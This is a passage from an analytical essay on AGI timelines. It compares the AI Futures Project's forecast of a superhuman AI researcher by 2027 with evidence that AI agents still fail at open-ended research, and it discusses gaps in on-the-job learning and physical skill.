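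The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably exist in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Such AI would be AGI by any of the three definitions above.

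The forecasters' main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculate from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, then extend this and related trends in several ways. Extrapolating the models' "research taste", their skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much faster staff say AI makes them work gives mid-2028. The forecasters' full model, in which faster research produces better AI researchers, gives February 2027.

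One strength of the forecast is that it doesn't depend on whether models reason like people. But it depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters' own model had given such a large speed-up by November a less than 4% chance, which is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model.

Their views have also changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Three months later, those forecasts had moved forward by a year or more. It is sensible to revise forecasts when the evidence changes, but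 these revisions suggest that the date could move again in the next few months, in either direction.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

On the same day as that forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also expect AI to improve quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But when they had leading AI agents do open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers.

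Both groups could be right about the present. If AI did 41% of a research team's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the team would finish in 59% of the time, or 1.7 times as fast, even if the AI could not complete a single project alone. Progress also depends on computing power, so AI would have to do a larger share of the work to speed up progress that much. The groups disagree about how soon AI will be able to do the rest of the work, which includes deciding what is worth studying and noticing that a result means less than it seems to.

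The remainder will probably be harder, because reinforcement learning needs something that scores each attempt, and scoring can be slow. If a test of a computer program takes a minute, an agent can run about 1.6 million tests in three years, while a medical researcher may spend those three years on one clinical trial. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, argues that AI has advanced most in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because they combine plenty of data with quick feedback and clear right answers. Extra intelligence helps less with the problems that remain.

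Mukunda's other evidence is about what intelligence can achieve once it exists. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80% went to plants for producing uranium and plutonium. This is a reason to expect AGI to change the world more slowly than its builders hope, but not to expect AGI itself to arrive later.

Slow feedback also affects people. An oncologist has to wait just as long for a trial to finish, and AGI only has to match the oncologist. But people become good at open-ended work after seeing few outcomes, whereas current training relies on very many. The distance to AGI therefore depends largely on whether skills that a model learns on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones.

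### Could any measured gap be the missing capacity?

Researchers have measured at least three large gaps between current systems and people. Any of them could replace X in the argument, though none is the inability to explain or to follow rules that Chomsky and his colleagues described.

The first is learning on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no marks for storing new memories, such as the name of someone it met yesterday or a new format for a balance sheet. Agents now get round this by keeping notes, and very long inputs let a model reread everything relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. A person with amnesia can do a lot with a notebook, but probably couldn't learn surgery from one. People can learn this way, present models mostly can't, and AGI plausibly needs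 to, but it's much less clear that the ability will take long to arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small module that keeps adjusting a model's weights as it works, though no one knows whether that would be reliable enough.

Physical skill is a wider gap. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge of late 2025, simulated robots attempted 50 household chores, and the winning entry scored 26% even with credit for partly finished ones. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. But AGI as defined here covers only cognitive tasks, so a system could reach it without being able to do physical ones. Someone who defines AGI as the ability to do any human job, including plumbing, should expect it later.

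Open-ended work is the best candidate. The rejected papers suggest that present agents can't do it at an expert's level, and a system that couldn't would fail to match people at science, management or politics. Most people can't write an acceptable research paper either, so this gap matters more under *Levels of AGI*, which uses skilled adults as its standard, than under a definition based on people in general. The forecasters and Kapoor and colleagues disagree about whether the gap will last. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation regularly with newer models. If expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers during 2027, the strongest remaining argument for a long wait will lose its main evidence.
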